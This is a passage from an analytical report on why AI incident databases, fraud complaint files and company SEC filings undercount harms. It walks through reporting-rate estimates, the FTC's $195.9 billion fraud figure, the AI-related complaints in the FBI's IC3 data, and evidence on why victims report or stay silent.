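The database had 657 incidents in May 2024 and 962 in March 2025. Mengesha and colleagues' count of 1,460, from 2026, continues the rise.

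The OECD's monitor starts from a much larger pool of news. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the company Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. In early December 2026 the OECD listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards, compared with the 14,530 that Mengesha and colleagues counted earlier in the year.

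The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* is accurately subtitled "Automated media discourse monitor" on its front page. According to the same page, AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. The falling share does not show that AI is becoming safer, because product launches and lawsuits between companies can add to the total amount of AI news. If incidents doubled from 50 to 100 while all AI news events rose from 1,000 to 4,000, the incidents' share would fall from 5 to 2.5 per cent.

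### A few submitters and the English-language press

As of May 2024, seven submitters had supplied more than 70 per cent of the incidents in the AI Incident Database, counting all anonymous contributors as one submitter, and four named people had supplied about half (Agarwal and Nene, 2025, *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*). *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found that the top submitters were current or former editors of the database.

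A small group's interests and spare time can affect how many incidents a database records. One prolific submitter told Richards and colleagues about looking for more articles on an incident until new ones added nothing or time ran out. The database held seven incidents about police use of ShotSpotter, which locates gunfire from sound recordings. Richards and colleagues caution that the focus on police technology may be an artefact of a small team of editors submitting many of the reports.

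Press coverage narrows the selection further. The Guardian was the most common source in Agarwal and Nene's data, with 143 reports, followed by The Verge and The New York Times. The other leading sources also publish mainly in English. In a second database, the AIAAIC repository of AI incidents and controversies, 424 of 905 entries concerned only the United States and 21 concerned India. India has about four times as many people, so American entries were about 80 times as common per person. Americans may well use more AI, but that alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

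Large companies also appear often. Richards and colleagues found a big technology firm among the developers or deployers in 35 per cent of incidents. Tesla, Facebook and Google headed Agarwal and Nene's list of deployers. Bias is harder to separate from exposure here, because a company with billions of users has more opportunities to cause harm and also attracts more press attention.

### Deciding what counts as an incident

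Agarwal and Nene examined six AIAAIC entries from 2024 and doubted that three of them were AI incidents. One was about scientific journals that had published papers with AI-written introductions, and it did not meet the OECD's definition. The other two were about companies training AI models on other people's images or videos, which would qualify only under some definitions. The OECD's own monitor does include disputes over training data. An entry for 2 December 2026 describes a lawsuit in which Icecat, a Dutch data company, accuses OpenAI of training ChatGPT on its product database without permission.

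Labels within a database can be unreliable too. Since 2023, editors of the AI Incident Database have tagged some reports as containing an official response from a developer or deployer. Richards and colleagues checked the 163 tagged reports and found that only five met the database's own definition. The others mostly recorded reactions from victims or lawmakers, or a company's remarks to a journalist. A researcher who relied on the tag would greatly overestimate how often companies officially respond to incidents.

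Combining the databases does not solve these problems. Agarwal and Nene found that the two databases shared only six fields: identifier, title, description, date, developer and deployer. The AI Incident Database had no field for country or sector, and AIAAIC did not record the harmed parties in the same way.

In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026), who founded the AI Incident Database, writes that he had hoped companies and governments would collect and share incidents. Eight years on, that has not happened in the way he hoped. Many companies keep user complaints and bug reports, but a frank written account of a harm could be used against them in court. McGregor adds that the database still "constantly refines" its criteria for accepting cases. Each refinement could be a small version of the break at Report Fraud, since editors may now accept an event they would have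 rejected in 2020.

### AI-enabled fraud in two kinds of file

Some harms belong in both a fraud complaint database and an AI incident database, so the two can be compared. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) puts the losses in its 22,364 AI-related complaints at $893,346,472, or 4.3 per cent of all losses reported to IC3 that year. According to PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams*, this was the first time in 25 years that the FBI had counted such complaints separately, so there is no earlier figure to compare.

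The FBI labels a complaint "AI-related" when it mentions AI. The count misses victims who never suspected AI, and it could include people who wrongly blamed AI or who lost money on a fake investment advertised as an AI trading system. The share of complaints with this label varies widely by type of crime.

| Type of crime | All complaints | AI-related | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | 4,356 | 6.0% |
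| Harassment and stalking | 21,557 | 763 | 3.5% |
| Employment fraud | 24,688 | 691 | 2.8% |
| Romance and confidence fraud | 23,159 | 626 | 2.7% |
| Fake technical support | 47,794 | 574 | 1.2% |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | 135 | 0.5% |
| Phishing and spoofing | 191,561 | 803 | 0.4% |

The shares are lowest for crimes committed largely through written messages, even though writing a convincing email is among the easiest things to do with a chatbot. The share is highest for investment fraud, where victims may see a fake video of a celebrity or hear a sales pitch about AI. Criminals may use AI more in some frauds than in others, but one would also expect this pattern if the label mostly tracked how visible the AI was to the victim.

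People aged 60 and over also mentioned AI less often than those aged 17 or younger, in 1.6 per cent of their complaints compared with 2.7 per cent. Older victims may be slower to suspect AI, or criminals may use different methods on them.

The FBI points out that AI-related investment losses came to $632 million, while all investment losses exceeded $8 billion, and concludes that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. That is probably true, but the two figures don't establish it, because they would look the same if most investment frauds used no AI. Evidence from the criminals, such as software and chat logs on computers that police seize, would be better.

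Victims rarely have evidence that would show whether a scammer used AI. A message from a chatbot reads much like one from a competent human writer, and few people record their phone calls. The FBI describes job interviews in which lip movements do not match the voice, but such flaws are becoming harder to spot. The FBI also says that investment scammers use AI to produce thousands of conversations that each look different. Each target sees only one of them, and someone would have to compare many to see that a machine had helped write them.

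The question may not have a yes-or-no answer. Many cryptocurrency investment scams run from compounds in Southeast Asia where trafficked people are forced to work. If one of these workers uses a chatbot to polish or translate a reply, the fraud involved AI but might have succeeded without it.

AI incident databases hold far fewer of these cases. Among incidents with no known developer or deployer, Richards and colleagues found 44 attempted or successful scams, nearly all using deepfakes (realistic fake images, videos or voices). IC3 received about 500 AI-related complaints in 2025 for each of those 44 incidents. The comparison is rough, because some scams may appear elsewhere in the database, one incident can cover many victims, and IC3's total includes extortion and harassment as well as fraud.

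The kinds of case differ as well. Many of the database's scams involve famous people. In one, a French interior decorator sent $850,000 to someone who posed as the actor Brad Pitt and claimed to need money for kidney treatment. The average loss in an AI-related IC3 complaint was about $40,000. A reader who knew these frauds only from the database would expect more celebrity cases and larger losses than the FBI sees. McGregor notes with some pride that The Guardian relied on the database's analysis to report that deepfake fraud had reached "industrial scale". The FBI's count, despite its faults, is much better support for a claim about scale.

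### What an incomplete file can do

One well-documented case is enough to prove that a kind of harm exists. The AI Incident Database has an entry on Almendralejo, a Spanish town where someone used an AI app to turn photographs of young girls into fake nudes, which then circulated. The entry shows that the danger is real, but it doesn't show how many other towns have had the same experience.

Files also preserve detail that a survey would lose. For a similar incident at a New Jersey high school, Richards and colleagues could trace how parents, the school, the police, the local council and members of Congress responded, and could see that the police never recovered any of the images. The most useful detail usually comes from an official investigation. Richards and colleagues cite a study that identified 24 sources of risk in the first crash in which a self-driving vehicle killed a pedestrian.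 The study was possible because public investigators had published their findings; press reports seldom contain that much detail.

Official records can also be more accurate than a survey for rare, serious harms that nearly always come to light. ONS prefers police figures for homicide. England and Wales had 512 homicides in the year ending June 2026, too few for a household survey to count reliably.

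Early warning needs surprisingly few reports. If each victim reports with probability *r*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* victims reports is

**1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ**

If 5 per cent of victims report, an authority has a 95 per cent chance of receiving at least one report once there are about 60 victims. If 0.1 per cent report, it takes about 3,000 victims. A complaint database can therefore reveal a harm early even when too few victims report to show how common it is. In 2025 the FBI identified 63 new variants of ransomware, software that locks a computer until the owner pays, from only about 3,600 complaints.

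Ransomware is a favourable case because criminals have to announce the attack to collect the money. IC3 also receives almost 3,000 complaints a day, so the first report of a new harm is useful only if an analyst recognises it as new. When victims cannot notice a harm, as with a lending model that marks down applicants from certain postcodes, *r* is zero and the database gives no warning, however many people are harmed.

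## Checking reports against known victims and known incidents

Complaint files cover only people who complained, and surveys depend on what people noticed, remember and will admit. A *matched-records study* starts from a list of known victims and checks how many appear in the reports. If a fraudulent company's files list 10,000 customers and the authorities received 200 complaints about it, the reporting rate is 2 per cent. The list includes victims whom surveys miss because they never realised the company had cheated them.

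A list of victims is hard to get because fraudsters rarely share their customer records. Researchers mostly depend on cases in which a regulator has taken the company to court.

### Nine companies and their customer lists

*Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?* (Raval 2018; published in *Marketing Science* in 2020) compares customer databases with lists of complaints in nine consumer protection cases. FTC staff found the cases by searching for recent ones that had both.

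| Case | Type of fraud | Victims | Complaints | Complaints per 1,000 victims | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case B | Undisclosed | 12,311,307 | 4,271 | 0.35 | $40–90 |
| Ideal | Payday loan applications | 2,010,169 | 1,403 | 0.70 | $30–40 |
| SimplePure | Dietary supplements | 681,124 | 650 | 0.95 | $90 |
| WinFixer | Computer security | 304,493 | 1,062 | 3.5 | $60 |
| Platinum | Payday loan applications | 69,576 | 510 | 7.3 | $110 |
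| PHLG | Money transfers for impostor scams | 2,641 | 289 | 109.4 | $500 |
| AdvStrategy | Business opportunity | 11,361 | 322 | 28.3 | $2,200 |
| Guidance | Business coaching | 6,696 | 193 | 28.8 | $1,600–8,000 |
| MoneyNow | Business opportunity | 1,801 | 259 | 143.8 | $2,800 |

The highest rate is about 400 times the lowest. Ideal bought the details of people who had applied for payday loans and charged their accounts without providing any service. About two million people lost money, but only 1,403 complained. *User Interaction with Digital Platforms* (Lew and Raval, 2026) still used this contrast to explain underreporting eight years later. People who lost thousands of dollars complained far more often, but even MoneyNow drew only about one complaint for every seven victims.

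The FTC's *Protecting Older Consumers 2024–2025* (2025), an annual report to Congress, splits the nine cases into two groups by mean loss. The average reporting rate was 2.0 per cent where the mean loss was under $1,000 and 6.7 per cent where it was higher. Both figures match the unweighted average of the rates in the table, which gives a case with 1,801 victims as much weight as one with 12 million.

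PHLG accounts for nearly all of the 2.0 per cent average. The other five small-loss cases average 0.26 per cent. PHLG was also unusual in that about 90 per cent of the complaints went to Western Union or MoneyGram, the firms that had sent the money, and reached Consumer Sentinel through them. Most frauds have no such intermediary collecting complaints.

There is also some doubt about what the rates measure. The FTC says the study checked whether each consumer named in the case records had complained, but in the 2018 version, Raval divides the number of complaints about a company by the number of people on its list. Some complaints could have come from people not on the list, such as those who spotted the fraud and paid nothing.

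### Why enforcement cases may not be typical

The FTC uses complaints to decide whom to investigate, so a fraud that nobody complains about is unlikely to become a case. That alone would make reporting rates in enforcement cases higher than the rate for fraud overall.

Raval's rule for including companies adds to the problem. He required at least 150 complaints about each company so that he had enough data for his statistics. MoneyNow had 1,801 victims, so it could qualify only if its complaint rate was above about 8 per cent. An identical scheme that drew 50 complaints would have been left out. Case B needed only one complaint for every 82,000 victims. The rule therefore pushes up the complaint rates of the small frauds in the study, and the three cases with losses above $1,000 are all small. Part of the difference between 2.0 and 6.7 per cent could be an artefact of this rule.

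An opposite bias could make the measured rates too low, because Consumer Sentinel deletes complaints after five years unless the legal team has saved them. Nobody knows how large either bias is.

### Where the victims lived

Raval compared the zip codes of victims and complainants and found that complaints often did not come from the places where the victims lived. In the Platinum case, majority-Black areas had nearly three times as many victims per head as the national average, but only 42 per cent more complaints. In the Ideal case, these areas had 162 per cent more victims and 82 per cent more complaints.

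He then compared areas across all nine cases, holding income, age, education and other features of each area constant. Complaints per victim were 61 per cent lower in an entirely Black area than in one with no Black residents, and 43 per cent lower in an entirely Hispanic area than in one with no Hispanic residents. In the individual cases, the estimate for Black areas was negative in all nine and statistically significant in six, while the estimate for Hispanic areas was negative in seven and significant in five. The pattern recurs in frauds as different as spyware and business coaching, so it is unlikely to be due to the particular customers of one company.

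A gap of this size can make complaints rank places in the wrong order. Suppose two towns have 10,000 residents each. In the first, fraudsters cheat 100 people and 4 per cent complain, so there are four complaints. In the second, they cheat 150 people and 2 per cent complain, so there are three. The first town looks worse hit, although the second has 50 per cent more victims.

Reporting rates from the nine cases reversed the result for Hispanic areas in Raval's adjusted Consumer Sentinel figures. In a version using 2015 fraud complaints, he weighted each area by how likely its residents were to complain. Half of all zip codes got a weight between 0.86 and 1.19, so their complaint rates barely changed, but the typical majority-Black zip code got 1.97, so each complaint from there counted nearly twice.

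| Type of area | Raw complaints per head | Estimated victims per head |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly all residents Black, compared with none | 30–40% higher | about 3.5 times as high |
| Nearly all residents Hispanic, compared with none | about 50% lower | about 10% higher |
| A quarter to half of residents Hispanic, compared with none | little different or lower | nearly 50% higher |

The size of the correction is much less certain than its direction, but Raval notes that the result agrees with the FTC's surveys, which also found much higher victimisation among minorities.

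### From $12.7 billion reported to $195.9 billion estimated

The FTC used the two average rates to estimate how much Americans lost to fraud in 2024. It divided the reported losses by the share of all losses that the reports were assumed to represent.

1. People who lost less than $1,000 each reported $154 million in total. At a 2.0 per cent reporting rate, the true figure is $154 million ÷ 0.02, or $7.7 billion.
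2. People who lost $1,000 or more reported $12.6 billion. At 6.7 per cent, the true figure is $12.6 billion ÷ 0.067, or about $188 billion.
3. The sum is about $196 billion. The FTC gives $195.9 billion, with the small difference due to rounding.

The FTC also made what it calls a very conservative estimate, which treats the largest losses separately. Of the $12.6 billion, $791 million came from people who lost between $1,000 and $10,000, and dividing that by 0.067 gives $11.8 billion. The remaining $11.8 billion came from people who lost $10,000 or more. The FTC assumed that every victim in this group had reported, so it left that figure unchanged. With the $7.7 billion of small losses, the total is $31.3 billion.

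The two estimates differ by a factor of six, and the whole difference comes from the reporting rate for losses of $10,000 or more. If *r* is that rate, then

**total losses = $19.5 billion + $11.8 billion ÷ *r***

| Reporting rate for losses of $10,000 or more | Estimated total for 2024 |
|---|---|
| 100% (the FTC's lower estimate) | $31 billion |
| 50% | $43 billion |
| 25% | $67 billion |
| 10% | $138 billion |
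| 6.7% (the FTC's higher estimate) | $196 billion |
| 3% | $413 billion |

Nobody has measured *r*. None of the nine cases had an average loss of $10,000 or more. Only 13 per cent of the people who reported a loss had lost that much, but their losses made up 93 per cent of the total reported. The FTC acknowledges that its estimates are highly sensitive to the assumption about *r*.

A matched-records study of large frauds would also have to measure the share of lost money that was reported, because that is what the formula divides by. The nine cases give only the share of victims who complained. The top band runs from $10,000 into the millions, and if the biggest losers are the most likely to report, the share of money reported will be higher than the share of victims who report. Dividing by the share of victims would then overstate the total.

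One rough check on a low reporting rate is to calculate how many victims it implies. In 2024, 5,125 people aged 60 or over reported losing more than $100,000. If they were 6.7 per cent of all such victims, about 76,000 older Americans lost that much that year, and more than 71,000 of them were missing from Consumer Sentinel. That is possible. A survey the size of the BJS one, in which each respondent represents about 4,800 adults, would be expected to include around 16 of these victims, compared with about one if every victim had reported. Sixteen is too few for a precise estimate but enough to distinguish a 6.7 per cent reporting rate from full reporting, provided that the victims were willing to talk to an interviewer.

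### Why $195.9 billion is not a ceiling

In testimony to Congress in March 2026, the FTC said the cost of fraud in 2024 could be "as high as $195.9 billion". It could be even higher, because the FTC averaged the nine cases in one reasonable way, and other ways of averaging them give much larger totals.

| Method of combining the nine cases | Rate, losses under $1,000 | Rate, losses of $1,000 or more | Estimated total for 2024 |
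|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average, as the FTC did | 2.0% | 6.7% | $196 billion |
| Plain average without PHLG | 0.26% | 6.7% | $248 billion |
| Middle (median) case | 0.22% | 2.9% | $507 billion |
| All victims pooled | 0.05% | 3.9% | $613 billion |

The larger totals are no more trustworthy. In the pooled version, Case B supplies four-fifths of the small-loss victims, so one unnamed company largely determines the reporting rate used for every small fraud in the country. But the table does show that nine cases are too few for a reliable estimate when the calculation divides by a reporting rate close to zero. An error of one percentage point hardly changes the estimated total when the rate is 50 per cent, but can double it when the rate is 2 per cent.

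The range is also getting wider. For people aged 60 and over, the FTC put 2024 losses at between $10.1 billion and $81.5 billion, a factor of eight. Its October 2026 report put their 2025 losses at up to $119.5 billion. *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting for Americans* (Novak, 2026) gives the lower figure as $13.5 billion, and *Reported fraud losses among older Americans hit $3 billion in 2025* (Inland News Today, 2026) gives it as $13.3 billion, so the factor is now about nine. Losses of $100,000 or more made up 70 per cent of the money older people reported losing, up from 68 per cent a year earlier. As more of the money is lost in amounts that no study has covered, the estimate gets less certain even though the number of reports keeps growing.

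### The 7.1 multiplier

Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* (2026) scales up the losses reported to the FBI's IC3, using the BJS survey's finding that 14 per cent of fraud victims told the police. It multiplies the $20.9 billion reported for 2025 by 7.1, which is roughly 1 divided by 0.14, and gets $148.2 billion.

A multiplier of this kind is valid only if the reporting rate and the number it scales up describe the same people, file and unit, and in this case all three differ.

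The 14 per cent is the share of victims who told the police. IC3 is a separate website, and a police report does not automatically appear in the FBI's file. The BJS survey estimates that 58,000 victims reported to IC3, or about 2 per cent. Using that rate would give a multiplier of about 52 and losses of more than $1 trillion. The IC3 estimate is too unreliable to support that figure, but the comparison shows that the loss estimate depends mostly on the choice of 14 per cent.

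The 14 per cent is also a share of victims, but the federation applies it to dollars. The victims who reported to the police accounted for about 45 per cent of the money lost, so a multiplier based on money would be about 2.2. That would turn $20.9 billion into $46 billion. The federation calls 7.1 the conservative choice because some studies find that only 4 or 5 per cent of victims report, but those figures are also shares of victims.

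The BJS survey asked individuals about personal frauds, but the IC3 total also includes business email compromise, in which criminals trick companies into paying false invoices or redirecting transfers. The federation scales those losses from $3.0 billion to $21.6 billion. We can't infer how often company finance departments contacted the FBI in 2025 from how often individuals told the police about frauds in 2017.

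The federation applies the same multiplier to AI-enabled crime, raising the figure from $893 million to $6.3 billion. The multiplier is meant to add victims who told nobody, but many of the missing cases are probably already in the FBI's file as ordinary fraud complaints. Correcting for those would require investigating a sample of those complaints to find out how many involved AI.

Using a single multiplier also adds no information about patterns in the losses. The federation ranks the states by "estimated true losses", but it multiplied every state's reported losses by the same number, so the order didn't change. Raval's results suggest the order would change if the multiplier reflected how readily people in each place complain.

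For 2024, the federation's method gives about $118 billion, which falls inside the FTC's range. This is weak support for either figure, because the range is wide enough to contain almost any guess and Consumer Sentinel includes some of the same IC3 complaints.

### Looking for known AI incidents in company filings

The closest AI counterparts to Raval's study take incidents from public databases and look for them in filings to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. Companies listed in the United States must file annual and quarterly reports, and current reports on major events, and can be held legally liable for misleading statements in them.

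In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) could link 307 of 1,389 incidents in the AI Incident Database, dated 2019 to 2026, to 21 listed American companies. They searched each company's filings for the 12 months after the incident. Only 4 of the 307, or 1.3 per cent, appeared as identifiable events. For another three, the filing mentioned a resulting lawsuit or investigation. For 278, the company described only a related risk in general terms, and for 22 the researchers found nothing relevant.

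The few incidents that did appear had mostly cost money or led to legal proceedings. Zillow, a property company, reported charges of about $304 million for closing a business that bought and sold homes based on an algorithm's price estimates. General Motors reported a $478 million restructuring adjustment at Cruise, its self-driving car company. Alphabet, Google's parent, had 86 incidents in the sample, more than any other company, but none of them appeared.

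Chincholikar and Chawla checked their search by reading every relevant filing for 40 of the 300 incidents that seemed to be missing, and found no overlooked disclosures. The check is somewhat limited because half of the 40 came from the 22 incidents with no related language at all, leaving only 20 from the much larger group with general warnings. Finding no misses among those 20 is compatible with a miss rate of up to about 14 per cent in that group, or some 39 incidents. Even then, about 85 per cent of the incidents would be absent from the filings.

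A larger study appears to contradict this result because it defines coverage more broadly. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combined three databases into 9,001 incidents and compared 1,901 of them with companies' filings from before and after the event. Filings covered half of those 1,901, but an incident counted as covered if the company had disclosed the same type of risk, out of 24 types, whether or not it mentioned the incident. For example, when Google's chatbot Gemini told a student to die, the incident counted as covered because Alphabet's filings already warned of that kind of risk. Chincholikar and Chawla would classify such a warning as general risk language.

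The studies do agree that companies rarely report their own incidents. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies had done so in 33 of 1,901 cases, or 1.7 per cent. The two studies' samples overlap, so their findings are only partly independent.

The broader measure helps show which harms companies leave out altogether. Filings covered the risk type in 67 per cent of incidents involving system failures, such as false output or security flaws, but in 2 per cent of those involving harms to society at large, such as disinformation or damage to the news media. In one of the latter, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80 per cent, and Alphabet's filings disclosed no risk of that type before or after.

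A company that warns about many risks will match many incidents by chance, so Allmendinger and colleagues shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents and counted again. Companies had already disclosed the risk in 62 per cent of system failures, compared with 54 per cent in the shuffled data, so the high coverage is weak evidence that they saw particular failures coming. For social harms, the real figure was 1 per cent and the shuffled one 29 per cent, so chance doesn't explain why companies had disclosed so few of these risks.

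The share of incidents whose type of risk never appeared in company filings fell from 68 per cent in 2022 to 26 per cent in the first half of 2026. Most of the drop probably reflects longer lists of AI risks in annual reports. But when a filing already covered the risk, companies later updated the passage with details of the incident in fewer than 3 per cent of cases.

### Why filings are an imperfect test

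SEC filings exist to inform investors. A company has to disclose what is *material*, meaning what a reasonable investor would probably consider important, and that depends on the company's size. An error that ruins someone's life may make no difference to the value of Alphabet. If so, its absence from the filings is not evidence that the company broke the law or hid anything, as both studies note. The SEC has a dedicated disclosure item for material cybersecurity incidents but none for AI incidents.

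Companies may also have acknowledged an incident elsewhere. Chincholikar and Chawla did not search earnings calls, company blogs, court records or announcements by regulators. And many AI developers file nothing with the SEC. Of the 9,001 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues collected, 6,771 involved no SEC-registered company. OpenAI, which was outside their sample for this reason, had more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet.

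The studies show that nobody could reconstruct the public record of AI incidents from what companies tell their investors, and that a general warning about AI risk is a poor sign that a company will describe an actual failure. They do not measure how often companies would report incidents to a safety regulator that asked for them.

They also cannot show how many AI incidents go unreported overall, because their lists come mainly from the press, and every incident on them had already come to public attention. Raval's lists came from the companies and included millions of people who had never complained to anyone. Since 4 of the 307 listed AI incidents appeared in SEC filings, one could multiply the number of incidents in filings by 77, but that would at best recover the incidents that journalists already knew about.

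A closer equivalent would be to compare a developer's internal records of user complaints and safety failures with the reports it sent to an authority. Raval had company records to work from only because the FTC had sued the companies.

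## Why victims stay silent and what makes them report

Company records can show how many victims never complained, but not why. Researchers can ask victims, or see whether more people report when reporting is easier or brings them money.

### The reasons victims give

*APP Fraud Survey 2025* (2025), from Britain's Payment Systems Regulator, covered authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which a fraudster tricks people into sending the money themselves. Of 506 people who had lost money this way since November 2024, 26 per cent reported it to nobody. The survey also asked 109 victims who had never tried to get a refund why they hadn't, and allowed them to choose several reasons.

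| Reason for not seeking a refund | Share of the 109 |
|---|---|
| Did not realise it was possible, or thought the money was gone for good | 46% |
| The amount was too small to bother | 36% |
| Thought it was their own fault | 32% |
| Did not know where to seek help | 27% |
| Expected a long, difficult process | 27% |
| Felt embarrassed | 26% |
| Did not think they had enough evidence | 22% |
| Did not trust their bank to help | 11% |

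With so few respondents, each percentage could be off by up to about nine percentage points. The question was about refunds, so the answers are only indirect evidence of why people don't tell the police.

The list leaves out people who have not yet realised that they are victims, though they often report later. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) cites an analysis of 594 investment frauds by Refundee, a company that handles victims' claims, which found that many victims took 18 months or longer to report them. People who pay for goods that never arrive find out much sooner, so a count of last year's shopping frauds is already nearly complete, while the count of investment frauds will keep growing for some time.

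Shame is common among fraud victims, but it's less clear that it stops them from reporting. The ONS found that victims felt shame, embarrassment or self-blame in 13 per cent of fraud incidents in England and Wales. In the Payment Systems Regulator's 2024 survey, 63 per cent of victims who had lost more than £1,000 felt embarrassed to talk to their peers about it. Yet in the 2025 survey, 26 per cent of the 86 victims who had lost that much had told the police, compared with 11 per cent of all victims. People can hide a fraud from their friends and still report it, especially when there is a lot of money to recover.

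Many people do not know where to report fraud. Only 29 per cent of respondents to a survey by Crest Advisory, a British consultancy, knew how to report online fraud, according to Police Professional's *People more worried about being victims of online fraud than other crimes*. Among the 109 victims in the table, only 27 per cent gave not knowing where to report as a reason. Most people probably do not need to know until somebody defrauds them.

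Victims who expect nothing to happen are often right about the police. The Police Foundation, a British think tank, cites research finding that only 3.5 per cent of the frauds reported in England and Wales are suitable for police investigation. But victims are too pessimistic about banks. In the 2025 survey, 71 per cent of victims who reported to their bank got at least some of their money back. Those who stayed silent may have had weaker cases, but many of them would probably have recovered some money too.

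The remaining reasons apply to victims who have little left to gain from reporting. Of the frauds in England and Wales that involved a loss, 70 per cent cost the victim less than £250, and most ended in a full refund. In an older survey, for the year ending March 2019, ONS asked victims why they had not told Action Fraud or the police. The most common answer was that they had reported the fraud to a financial institution instead, so the record of their case is in a bank's files.

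Removing an obstacle and seeing whether reports increase is a better test of why victims stay silent than asking them for their reasons. A victim who never thought about reporting can still pick a reason from a list, and "too small to bother" is easier to admit than embarrassment. The 109 victims gave more than two reasons each on average, and their answers don't show whether removing one of those obstacles would have been enough to make them report.

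### The FTC's new complaint form

The FTC did this when it replaced its fraud-reporting website in October 2020. In *Amplifying Consumers' Voice*, Grosz and Raval (2025) used the switch as a natural experiment, a real change that happens to create a fair comparison.

In the FTC's tests, users had found the old site cluttered and its categories confusing. A warning on one of the first screens that the agency could not resolve individual complaints made many feel they were wasting their time. The new site cut the process from seven steps to two, and let people tell their story in the first step instead of the sixth. The FTC also used the home page to ask visitors to protect their community, and moved the warning further down.

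The FTC did not announce the change in advance. People who came to complain on 21 October and people who came on 22 October were therefore likely to be much alike, except that they saw different forms. Grosz and Raval compared them with a *regression discontinuity design*. They took the number of complaints on each of the 60 days before and after the switch, and fitted one straight line to each period, allowing for differences between days of the week. The estimated effect is the gap between the two lines on the day of the switch:

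**complaints = trend + day-of-the-week effect + jump × (0 before the switch, 1 after it)**

A gradual rise in fraud would make the lines slope upwards but would not open a gap between them. The method assumes that nothing else affecting complaints changed abruptly on the same day.

Completed online complaints jumped by about 33 per cent (a difference of 0.28 in logarithms, which economists often read as 28 per cent). Complaints to the CFPB and the Better Business Bureaus did not jump, so a sudden wave of fraud is an unlikely explanation. Phone complaints to the FTC fell by about 9 per cent, although the fall was not statistically significant. Some callers may have moved online, but they could account for only a small part of the increase, because a year earlier the FTC had received only about half as many complaints by phone as online.

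The extra complaints came from visitors who would otherwise have given up. The number of visitors did not rise, but the share who completed a complaint rose by 7 percentage points. Given the size of the increase in complaints, this implies that only a fifth to a quarter of visitors completed a complaint on the old site, and that fewer than a third did on the new one. Some of the rest may only have wanted information. Publicity probably mattered little, since Google searches for phrases such as "report scam" barely changed, and online complaints rose by only about 4 per cent after a later press release about the site.

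The FTC introduced the shorter form and the appeal to public spirit on the same day, so the study cannot separate their effects. It also measures only the immediate jump, not any later growth from the agency's outreach. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. *Hassle Costs and Consumers’ Voice* (Grosz and Raval, 2023), an earlier draft, put the effect at 40 per cent.

### Who the extra complainants were

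The new form did not close the racial gap in complaints. Grosz and Raval estimated complainants' race or ethnicity from their names and found that complaints rose by 31 per cent among white consumers, 34 per cent among Asian consumers, 27 per cent among Black consumers and 24 per cent among Latino consumers. When they also used zip codes, the increases for Black and Latino consumers were slightly smaller.

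They see this as support for Raval's earlier view that Black and Latino victims complain less because they feel alienated from society, not because complaining is difficult. The result fits that view but is only a weak test of it, because a better form can help only people who reach the website, and the number who reached it did not rise.

By another measure, more complaints did seem to come from under-represented places after the redesign. Raval's zip-code weights are higher where victims are less likely to complain, and the average weight rose by about 9 per cent. However, the share of complainants who gave a zip code also rose, by 9 percentage points, so some of the change could come from people who would have complained anyway, but without giving a zip code.

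The new complaints were also 36 per cent shorter, and their language was about one school grade simpler. Less educated people may have started to complain, or the form may have led everyone to write less. More people gave their age and the name of the company or person who had cheated them, so the data were not poorer overall.

### More complaints and a different mix

The redesign changed the mix of frauds in the file. It also changed the complaint categories, so Grosz and Raval trained a language model to sort the old and new complaints into the same five groups. The model chose the right group 61 per cent of the time. Complaints about telemarketing rose by 66 per cent and complaints about impostor scams by 53 per cent. The 7 per cent rise in complaints about spam texts and emails was not statistically significant.

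Telemarketers and impostors take money from few of the many people they contact. Someone who hangs up on a fake tax official has nothing to recover, and reports the call only to help others. That person may fill in a form that takes two minutes but not one that takes twenty. Grosz and Raval estimate that 42 per cent of the added complaints were about impostors, compared with 18 per cent of the complaints people would have made anyway.

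With these shares, a new form can create a false trend. Suppose a file held 100 complaints before the change, 18 of them about impostors. The new form adds 28 complaints, about 12 of which concern impostors. The file now holds 30 impostor complaints out of 128, so their share has risen from 18 to 23 per cent, even though impostors made no more calls than before.

An analyst comparing complaints before and after October 2020 would therefore need a separate correction for each type of fraud. Dividing every category's count by 1.28 would overstate telemarketing fraud and understate spam. Even separate corrections would be reliable only around the date of the switch, because people's use of the new site may have changed later.

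The evidence is less clear on whether the added complaints involved less serious harm. In the 2023 draft, these complaints were less likely to include a loss. In the later version, the share of complainants reporting a loss did not change, but words such as "refund" and "purchase" became less common.

Some of the increase was not new reporting. Complaints about identity theft rose after the FTC shrank its link to the separate website that handles them. The menu of categories mattered too. Words such as "vehicle" and "repair" became more common after the FTC made car sales and repairs a main category. The new menu also had a "something else" option for people whose problem fitted no other category. Such an option helps people finish the form, but it can hide what happened to them. In England and Wales, where the counting rules have not kept up with new kinds of fraud, "other fraud" was the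 most common code in the 13 months to March 2025, with 25 per cent of recorded offences, according to the Office for Statistics Regulation.

### Where refunds send the reports

In the Payment Systems Regulator's 2025 survey, 68 per cent of victims said that getting their money back mattered most to them, while 9 per cent chose seeing the fraudster in jail and 6 per cent a police investigation. Accordingly, 56 per cent had told their bank, 25 per cent the platform where the fraud took place and 11 per cent the police. The FTC appealed to a less personal motive when it launched the new site, telling people that every report was "helping to protect your community".

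The prospect of a refund leads victims to report fraud to whoever would pay it, but public authorities learn about these cases only if the payer passes the reports on, as Western Union and MoneyGram did in the PHLG case. A refund may also make victims less likely to report to the police, since 51 per cent of those in the survey agreed that they would consider the fraud resolved once they had all their money back.

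### When refunds became compulsory

British banks and payment firms have had to refund most victims of authorised push payment (APP) fraud since 7 October 2024, up to £85,000 per claim. The victim's bank and the one that received the money each pay half. Previously, many large banks followed a voluntary code. In 2023 they returned 68 per cent of the money their customers lost, while most other firms returned 17 per cent.

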